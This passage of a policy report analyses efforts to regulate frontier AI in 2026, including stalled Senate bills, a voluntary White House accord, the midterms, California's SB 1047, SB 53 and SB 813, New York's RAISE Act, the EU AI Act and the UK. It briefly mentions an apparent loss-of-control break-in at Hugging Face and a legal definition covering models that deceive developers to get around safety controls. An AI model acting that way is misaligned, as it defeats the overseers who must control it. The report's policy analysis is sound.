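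The bills had sponsors from both parties but no timetable. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 15 September that senators expected none of the three main Senate proposals to advance. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that on the same day Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing their leaders for a vote.

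#### One objection in the Senate

On 16 September John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate to advance his AI kill-switch bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it. *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026) describes this as the Senate stopping the bill, but there was no vote, so nobody knows how many senators agreed with Paul.

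Paul argued that Congress should understand the technology before imposing broad requirements. An open-ended rule might apply to search engines and medical software, and he asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into a program that analyses prescriptions. He offered a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence instead. Kennedy turned that down because another study would mean more delay.

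Paul and Kennedy each had a good point. Paul was really objecting to vague wording, and a threshold such as the one in the FRONTIER Act would exclude most prescription software. Kennedy could point out that Congress had already spent much of 2023 studying AI in Schumer's forums. But his bill would protect people only from models that a company runs on its own computers, because a developer's switch cannot stop copies that other people have downloaded.

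#### The case against haste

President Trump called the warnings a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that the government already had enormous criminal and regulatory power over the companies. The claim about existing powers is a serious argument, close to Dickinson's view. A prosecutor could charge someone who used AI to break into a company, but existing law is less useful against a danger that exists before anyone commits an offence, such as a trained model that its developer cannot control.

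Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said that fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated and that companies could regulate themselves. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) quotes his main reason, which is that with a moratorium "we will lose our edge to China". This is a strong objection to the pause that Senator Bernie Sanders proposed, because a pause in the US alone would not stop Chinese developers. It is a much weaker objection to audits and incident reports, which would take some of a company's time but let it keep developing AI.

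Tillis, who was about to retire, rejected the word "hoax" but wanted companies to take the lead. He suggested a "kind of Manhattan Project" in which they would work out how to regulate themselves, and Congress could then turn some of the results into law. The Manhattan Project is an odd model for private companies restraining themselves, because it was a secret government programme to build a bomb as fast as possible.

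Republican leaders in the Senate did not rule out a law, but they spent little time on it. John Thune, the majority leader, said he was still working with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, on what he thought was the right approach. His deputy, John Barrasso, saw no solution close to a vote and mentioned other priorities. Several senators said their party had not discussed AI regulation in depth at its policy lunch that week, although the subject was getting heavy news coverage.

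On 16 September, Everett and Gold wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (2026) that the window before the midterm elections was "essentially shut". Kennedy told them that a broader AI bill would be impossible before the elections and probably also in the "lame duck" session, the weeks between an election and the start of the new Congress. By 29 September, the Commerce Committee talks had stalled too. In *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026), Everett and Gold quote Cruz expressing frustration that the parties still had not reached an agreement.

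### The voluntary accord

Also on 29 September, Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House. They agreed to measures such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The accord leaves room for later regulation, but it is voluntary, so no court can punish a company that breaks it.

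The accord can be useful even without legal force, because it took effect at once and auditors who start work now may learn which checks are worth requiring later. But companies can leave it, and they have the most reason to do so when an audit would delay an important product. Nat Purser, who works for an institute that supports compulsory audits, adds that as models become more powerful, it gets harder to understand why they act as they do, which makes oversight harder.

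The accord didn't close the policy window, as it could have if legislators had decided that the companies had solved the problem. In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published a framework that would require safety standards, continuous testing and reports of serious failures. Other Democratic senators backed a permanent AI safety board in the Commerce Department.

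### The November election

On 3 November the Democrats won both chambers. They will hold at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate when the new Congress meets in January 2027.

AI was an issue in the campaign, mostly because of data centres. In an NBC exit poll, 23 percent of voters called the subject "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called it a "major" factor, but accounts differ on what the subject was. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, say it was data centres, while Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* says it was AI and data centres. This difference affects whether the poll supports claims of a mandate for safety laws.

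Voters' opposition to data centres themselves is much clearer. In the NBC poll, 76 percent would oppose a new data centre in their community, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also found large majorities opposed. One count listed 41 local measures to restrict data centres in ten states, and the industry lost all but one of these votes. People gave many reasons, including electricity prices and the fear of losing their jobs. Voters were still more concerned about the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy than about data centres.

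Polls in 2023 and 2024 suggested that few voters would punish a legislator over AI. This election gave politicians reason to think that some will, at least if a data centre raises their utility bills. An AP-NORC poll in September found that 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, but that answer could reflect fear of unemployment as easily as fear of extinction. Legislators could satisfy many of these voters without doing anything about catastrophic risk.

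The Senate's next step on AI was about electricity. On 9 November it voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would change federal construction permits and protect households from the cost of powering data centres. No bill on frontier AI safety has had a comparable vote.

#### What the new majority can do

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, a minority's right to block a final vote. If all 56 Democrats supported a bill, they would need four Republicans to join them. President Trump could then veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member votes. Democrats would therefore need 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 30 in the House.

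Winning over four Republican senators seems feasible, since Hawley and Kennedy already have their own bills and Cruz said in November that he hoped the parties would find common ground on "addressing catastrophic risk". Winning over eleven would be much harder. Democrats could avoid the filibuster with the budget procedure they used for the 2022 climate law, but it is for taxes and spending, and the president can also veto bills passed this way.

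#### Who should write the law?

Democrats first argued about procedure. On 19 November Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado asked the two candidates for Senate leader, Schumer and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, for their plans on AI. He wanted a select committee (a temporary committee for one subject) because several existing committees each deal with part of AI. "There's a perception that we haven't done anything", he said.

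Van Hollen replied on 22 November, promising to pursue a basic safety law within 100 days. It would require independent evaluations of the leading developers and clarify liability for damage, including damage from models they never release. He preferred a joint committee of both chambers. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader* (Giella, 2026) reports that he also wanted existing committees to use their oversight powers. Schumer's office said he was preparing an ambitious agenda with the incoming committee heads. On 1 December, Senate Democrats re-elected Schumer as their leader. He had not said whether he supported a joint committee.

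A single committee could combine rules on testing, liability and chips in one bill, and its members would have time to learn the subject. But it would take power from the heads of existing committees, whose help it would need. Cruz said that moving the issue out of his committee and others "makes no sense", and Ron Wyden, who will chair the Finance Committee, wanted to see the details first. In the House, some incoming committee heads lobbied against a similar panel to protect their authority. Setting one up could take months, and a select committee often can't send a bill to the floor itself.

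House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November. It has more than two dozen members, who plan to help write bills and to advise Congress when an AI system malfunctions or someone compromises it. A caucus is an informal group, so it can't delay or advance a bill, and it doesn't take powers away from anyone else.

#### Trahan's rewrite

The election also changed the FRONTIER Act. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a new version with "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws that protect people better than the federal law does.

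Suppose federal law gives developers three days to report a serious incident, while one state gives them one day and another gives them ten (invented figures). The original bill would have barred states from adding new duties of this kind for three years. Under a federal floor, developers would have to report within one day in the first state and three days in the second. Someone would still have to decide which law is more protective when they differ in several ways, for example if a state sets a shorter deadline but covers fewer incidents.

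Matt Schruers, who leads a trade association for technology companies, wants one standard for all 50 states. He argued at a panel on 1 December that companies already face conflicting rules, such as laws that make them check users' ages but restrict the personal data they could use to do it. He said such conflicts would be especially expensive for small businesses. His association estimates that preempting state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, almost all of it extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate rests on the association's own assumptions.

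Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, answered that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The estimates of progress that Barnett cites support him. Even at the slowest rate, a factor of three a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about one twenty-seventh as many in three years, and the bill would no longer cover its developer. States could not close that gap with their own audit or reporting rules until the three years were over. Fiefia did agree that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

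Trahan's new version would also require audits and disclosure when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. These amendments strengthen the bill, whereas weaker ones might have been a sign that the time to regulate AI was running out. But Obernolte had not accepted them by the end of November, and Trahan may go ahead without him. Without its Republican co-author, the bill might pass the House easily but be less likely to become law.

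### Chip controls as a safety measure

The most likely federal action in December 2026 concerns chips, and its supporters talk mainly about China. In late October, *The New York Times* reported that American intelligence officials regarded a woman close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as a Chinese intelligence asset. Her former employer, a large Nvidia customer, already faced allegations of helping to supply China with restricted chips. Huang resigned in November, and Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later after President Trump intervened.

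Members of both parties then tried to add export rules to the annual defence bill. One proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China and stop Chinese companies from using such chips remotely. Speaker Johnson and House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries supported adding restrictions.

Barnett also wants governments to know where chips are and to keep them out of places inspectors cannot reach. An export law could therefore keep part of the technical window open even if lawmakers care only about competition. It could also make a later agreement harder, since China would have less reason to accept inspections from a country trying to hold it back.

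### Did the window close?

| Period | Comparisons and frames | Main proposals | Federal result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–2024 | Atom bomb, printing press, medicines | Licences, research money | A road map |
| 2025 | Race with China | Moratorium on state laws | Senate rejects it 99 to 1; law against fake intimate images |
| January–August 2026 | Race with China, one national standard | White House framework, FRONTIER Act | No law |
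| September–October 2026 | Extinction, loss of control, Manhattan Project | Kill switches, testing, a ban on superintelligence | Voluntary accord |
| November–4 December 2026 | National emergency, nuclear freeze, electricity bills | Floor preemption, a new committee, chip controls | No law yet |

The policy window for regulating AI opened partly in 2023, nearly closed in 2025 and reopened in September 2026, too close to the election for Congress to use it. The election then replaced the leaders who had declined to schedule a vote. By the end of 2025, the debate had shifted from danger to competition, and an observer might have concluded that the chance to regulate had gone. Observers of the climate debate made the same mistake after 2010, though that debate took more than eleven years to reverse, compared with less than one for AI.

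Nuclear weapons remained the favourite comparison, but people used them to support opposite policies. Hawley cited the bomb as a warning, while Tillis cited the Manhattan Project as a model. In December a group called Irreplaceable began a campaign to halt frontier AI, modelled on the 1980s movement to freeze nuclear arsenals. Its director argued that a pause would give Congress time to write a good law. The House passed a nuclear freeze resolution in 1983, but the Senate rejected it.

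### Why has concern not become law?

People who want regulation see the delay as a failure of will. Sanders said in November that Congress was "way, way, way behind where it should be". In their view, members have had workable proposals since 2023 but have repeatedly chosen something easier, first closed forums, then a road map, then a voluntary accord, while the companies became richer and their models more dangerous. The breach at Hugging Face gave Congress warning of a possible catastrophe without doing the public lasting harm, and Congress has still not acted.

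Opponents of quick regulation can reply that the delay has prevented some bad laws. Nobody in 2023 knew which systems should need a licence, and a licensing agency might have protected the few companies that could afford to comply with its procedures. The bills of 2026 are more precise, and some address problems that Congress had barely discussed before, such as AI systems that help to build their successors. States could also try out their own rules in the meantime, because the Senate had refused to stop them.

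The second reading explains why a licensing law might have been premature, but not why there was no simple reporting law. The FRONTIER Act uses the same threshold, 10²⁶ operations, that President Biden's October 2023 order used to decide which developers had to report to the government. Three years of waiting produced no better threshold, and for most of that time the government received fewer reports it could have learned from.

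The first reading also leaves out the president's veto. Since January 2025, even a determined majority would have faced a president who opposes restrictions, and it still will in 2027. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University suggests that Democrats try to match their proposals to the White House framework of March 2026, which asks Congress to protect children, limit electricity costs, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach Americans to use AI. A bill on those subjects could probably get the president's signature. It could also let both parties tell voters they had regulated AI, even though the bill did not address the risk of catastrophe.

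## Have California, New York, the EU and the UK acted or pulled back?

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws on frontier AI safety, but Congress has not. The British government promised a law in 2024 and has not yet published a bill. The two states moved quickly, but only after their legislators gave up much of what they had first wanted. The EU took far longer and added rules along the way.

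### California's first attempt

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. His allies argued for it by citing the most extreme dangers. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing that June, quotes the Center for AI Safety's sentence about pandemics and nuclear war in full. It also quotes AI company employees who warned of human extinction, and a think tank's view that waiting for concrete harm would almost certainly mean regulating too late.

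The version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) that reached the governor was meant to prevent "critical harm", a threshold far below extinction. This threshold covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from either a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or an AI that acted with little supervision and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. The definitions set no number for "mass casualties".

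The bill applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing to train. The most advanced models of June 2024 had used about a tenth of that many operations, so it would have covered none of them.

Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, write a safety plan and be able to shut down every copy it controlled. It would have been barred from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From January 2026 it would have needed an outside audit every year, and it would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used for training, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the penalty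 for a first violation could have reached $10 million.

Legislators had already softened the bill by then. The June version created a Frontier Model Division to accredit auditors and receive safety plans, and it required "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk. The final version dropped the division and required only "reasonable care", which a developer can take without being sure its model is safe. However, it would have started audits earlier than the June version, which set them for 2028.

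The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

#### The veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he objected to the bill's method. He argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models might give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models could prove just as dangerous. He also criticised the bill for applying strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, regardless of where people would use it.

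His point about size has some force, since the Assembly committee had admitted that models above the threshold might be harmless. But officials can check a model's size before anyone uses it, while they would need the kind of tests the bill required to learn how dangerous it is. The complaint about context fits everyday harms, such as biased hiring, better than catastrophic ones, because a model that can help design a virus is dangerous wherever someone runs it.

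CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, welcomed the veto and said the bill would have stifled innovation. In Economic Security California Action's *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024), one of the bill's sponsors said Newsom had forfeited the country's "most promising opportunity" for responsible rules. Newsom signed another frontier AI bill exactly one year after the veto, so regulation was still possible, though in a much more modest form.

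### SB 53 and the turn to disclosure

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener based SB 53 on their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

Companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have over $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. Companies with less revenue that train models this large must publish a simpler report. All of them must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens someone's life. The law also protects employees who warn about dangers. It sets no safety standard and, unlike SB 1047, doesn't require companies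 to be able to shut a model down or ban them from releasing a dangerous one.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of contributing, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The 2022 forecasting tournament set its threshold at about 800 million deaths, which is 16 million times higher. A law needs a low threshold to catch warning signs, but a "catastrophic risk" that a company reports in California will usually be much smaller than the disasters forecasters have in mind.

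Wiener accepted many of the cuts late, after the privacy committee had approved a stronger version in July 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists them. Among other things, the amendments:

- removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030
- reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million
- raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million
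- replaced public risk assessments of models that companies use internally with confidential summaries for the state's emergency office
- limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm

The last change could matter for events like the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. Under SB 53, a loss of control is a critical incident only if it kills or injures someone. A model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls can count without an injury, but only if the deception materially raises the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. So it is unclear whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report the break-in. SB 1047 would have counted any case in which a model acted without a user's request and demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, which fits the break-in much better.

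#### Did SB 53 answer the veto?

MultiState's *California's Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again* explains that Wiener required reports from smaller companies because of Newsom's concern about small developers. But the requirement applies only to companies that have trained a very large model. The small, specialised models Newsom had warned about remain outside the main rules.

So Newsom signed a law with the feature he had criticised most. Perhaps the cost to companies had mattered more to him than his message suggested. A more generous explanation is that a disclosure law is less likely to create a false sense of security, because it isn't presented as a way to keep dangerous models off the market.

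#### The debate in committee

The privacy committee reconsidered the bill on 11 September 2025 (transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2025). Diane Dixon, the Republican vice-chair, asked Wiener what his worst scenario was and whether AI could "destroy the human race". He cited weapons of mass destruction and attacks on the banking system or the electricity grid, but didn't mention extinction. He repeatedly called his bill "light touch".

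Dixon also asked whether people with bad intentions would obey the law. Wiener conceded that some would not, but pointed out that the law covers the large companies whose models such people might use, and that those companies can make their models harder to misuse. When she worried about innovation, he answered that a disaster with no rules in place would provoke a much harsher reaction. Even someone who mainly fears regulation can accept that argument for regulating early.

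The committee approved the bill by 12 votes to 1. In the final votes, the Assembly passed it by 59 to 7 and the Senate by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Opposition in the Assembly had more than halved since the vote on SB 1047.

### Audits become voluntary

California returned to outside checks in 2026 with Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813. The first version, from February 2025, would have let approved private bodies certify AI systems and given developers of certified models some protection in court, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* (2026). The bill as it stood in January 2026 would have set up a state AI safety commission, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026).

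Neither idea survived. The law that Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to write criteria for "independent verification organizations" by January 2028. Developers may pay an approved organisation, but the payment can't depend on what it finds. Nobody has to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case.

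Senator Jerry McNerney called his AI safety bill a "landmark law" in his office's press release, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, though the release also describes the framework as voluntary. SB 1047 would have made audits compulsory from 2026. Under current law, California will have official criteria for auditors by 2028, but there is no date from which developers must use an auditor.

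The retreat has a practical explanation as well as a political one. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection chose 2030 as the start date for its proposed audits to give a young auditing industry time to grow. Compulsory audits achieve little if nobody is competent to carry them out. SB 813 could make a later requirement workable by setting standards for auditors first. Dropping the protection in court also helps, because a developer can't use a lenient certificate to defend itself against victims' claims. Still, the number of auditors would grow faster if companies had to hire them.

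### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, about three months after its sponsors introduced it. Like SB 1047, it would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It allowed penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, its standard for attributing harm to a developer was narrower than SB 53's because the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did.

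Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's bill in December 2025, the same month President Trump issued his order against state AI laws. She signed after legislative leaders agreed to amend the bill, a common practice in New York. The amended act closely follows California's SB 53. It doesn't ban the release of dangerous models, and its maximum penalties are $1 million and $3 million. But developers must report a serious incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and the act creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator.

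New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, as Mondaq reported in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). WXXI News reported in October that developers would have to register from November 2026.

Illinois's SB 315 is the next step on audits. A strict audit rule in one large state could have effects well beyond that state, because a developer generally trains one model for the whole country. A weakness that an auditor finds for Illinois is also present in the product Californians use.

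### The European Union

The EU's AI Act began as a product safety law. In April 2021, the European Commission proposed banning a few uses of AI, such as scoring citizens on their behaviour, and imposing strict duties on "high-risk" uses, such as choosing whom to hire. These use-based rules fit general-purpose models badly because the same model can write a poem, screen job applicants or help with a laboratory experiment.

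Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins (2024), in *Comparative Global AI Regulation*, write that ChatGPT's release in November 2022 caught European policymakers off guard. By the time negotiators reached a deal on the EU's AI Act in December 2023, they had added a parallel set of rules for general-purpose models. The strictest rules apply to models "of systemic risk", and the act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations falls into this category. Providers must tell the Commission about these models and meet safety and security requirements.

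The threshold was reportedly a compromise between the Parliament and the Commission, one side wanting 10²⁴ and the other 10²⁶. It is ten times lower than California's, so it covers more models, but neither number is based on a measurement of danger. Lobbying also influenced the act. President Macron of France pressed for exemptions for open-source developers such as the French company Mistral, and the act exempts many open models from some duties, though not those with systemic risk.

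The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, order a company to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A hypothetical company with a turnover of €10 billion would face a maximum fine of €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

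#### The duties the EU postponed

The EU also pulled back in 2026, but on a different part of the act. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July, The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The main duties for high-risk uses were due to apply six days later, on 2 August, and the package delayed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that other safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, it delayed the duties from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

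The postponed "high-risk" duties mostly concern harm to individuals, such as an unfair refusal of a job or a loan, rather than catastrophic danger. The EU's powers over frontier models began on schedule. The omnibus that delayed the high-risk duties also added bans on AI-generated child sexual abuse material and on intimate images of people without their consent, from December 2026.

The delay does show that a deadline set in law can change. It gave more time to businesses that were slow to prepare, and those that prepared early spent money sooner than they needed to. Companies may remember this when the next deadline approaches, including one for frontier models.

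### The United Kingdom

British politicians discussed extreme risks from AI before most others but kept that discussion separate from legislation. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces this pattern through official documents. In 2016, a House of Commons committee wanted further study before any regulation. In 2018, a House of Lords committee wrote that many hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality" and that the real risks were more mundane. Boris Johnson, then prime minister, warned the UN about "pink-eyed terminators" in 2019, but in 2022 his government told existing regulators to avoid "hypothetical or low risks" and to regulate the use of AI rather than the technology.

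After ChatGPT's release, the UK government worried that this might not be enough. In November 2023 it hosted the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park, and secured a declaration that the United States and China signed. It also founded the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, to study the most advanced models. But it did not propose rules for the companies that build these models.

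The Labour Party promised such rules before winning the July 2024 election. Ritchie and colleagues note that it had not delivered them a year later. The government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026 lists no frontier AI bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator.

The committee is asking for much more than Labour had promised. A frontier bill could bind a handful of companies, while a comprehensive one would also have to cover employers, police forces and other users of AI, who would all have views on its contents. If ministers combine the two, the frontier rules may be delayed until they have settled the rest.

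There are arguments for the government's caution. It wants AI to help the economy grow, and Ritchie and colleagues point out that Britain lacks Washington's direct influence over the industry and has a smaller market than the EU. A developer that disliked a British law could release its models there later or not at all. Ritchie and colleagues still recommend a flexible regulator for the most advanced AI.

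Britain also hired technical experts before writing a law, which is useful because new regulators often spend their first years recruiting. But the institute depends on companies' cooperation to test their models, and companies have the least reason to cooperate when they expect a bad result.

### From first proposal to enforceable duty

The table shows the time from the first public proposal until an authority could enforce a duty on developers or, for high-risk uses, on the companies that supply or use the systems.

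| Measure | First proposed | Enforceable from | Years | Final text compared with the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: SB 1047, then SB 53 | February 2024 | January 2026 | 1.9 | Weaker: no compulsory audits, shutdown duty or ban on release |
| California: SB 813 | February 2025 | No duty on developers | – | Mixed: voluntary, but no legal protection for certified models |
| New York: RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 1.8 | Weaker: no ban on release, lower penalties |
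| EU: general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2026 | 5.3 | Stronger: the proposal had no separate rules for them |
| EU: high-risk uses | April 2021 | December 2027 and August 2028 | 6.6 and 7.3 | Stronger on fundamental rights, but postponed |
| UK: frontier bill | July 2024 | No bill | 2.4 so far | No text to compare |

The EU's 5.3 years include 19 months before ChatGPT existed. The rules for general-purpose models took 3.7 years from ChatGPT's release, still about twice as long as in California and New York. Both states' laws took less time than most past nuclear, biological and climate rules, which fits the idea that a legislature can move fast when it needs no other government's consent. Illinois is not in the table because its bill builds on the other states' laws.

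Kingdon's model of policy windows may explain why ChatGPT had different effects in Brussels and London. When ChatGPT was released, the EU was already negotiating a bill, and members of the Parliament could add new rules to it. The British government had only a plan to rely on existing regulators, and a British government didn't promise a bill until eight months after the summit. Two cases can't prove that having a bill ready made the difference, especially as the EU was already more willing to regulate technology.

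### Did failure narrow the law or prepare it?

One reading of this record is that each defeat limited how strong the next bill could be. After the veto of SB 1047, Wiener wrote a weaker bill and then weakened it further. Hochul could have insisted on New York's stronger text but adopted the California model. SB 813 then made audits optional. A legislator who in 2027 proposes a ban on releasing dangerous models will have to explain why the governors of two large Democratic states would not accept one. Weak laws can also prevent stronger ones, and SB 53 already stops Californian cities and counties from making their own rules on how frontier developers handle catastrophic risk.

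The other reading is that SB 1047 made later laws easier to pass. It led to the expert group whose report shaped SB 53, and it gave companies time to work out what they could accept. Anthropic supported SB 53, and industry groups that still opposed it thanked Wiener for his changes. New York then had a tested text to copy. These modest state laws have not stopped members of Congress from proposing the FRONTIER Act, which would go further than California's law, though Congress has not passed any such law.

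The ban on release that California dropped was what Casper and colleagues call substantive regulation. Leaving it out until officials can recognise a dangerous model is easy to defend as preparation. California also dropped audits, public risk assessments and reports of near misses. These are process regulation, and they would have given officials the knowledge they lack. Removing them looks much more like narrowing, although there is a real shortage of auditors.

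The first official evidence on how SB 53 works is due on 1 January 2027, when the state's emergency office must send the legislature an anonymised summary of the incidents it has reviewed. The Department of Technology must advise by the same day on whether to change the definition of a frontier model. Legislators will have to pass another bill to change the computing threshold, whereas SB 1047 would have let an agency change it by regulation.
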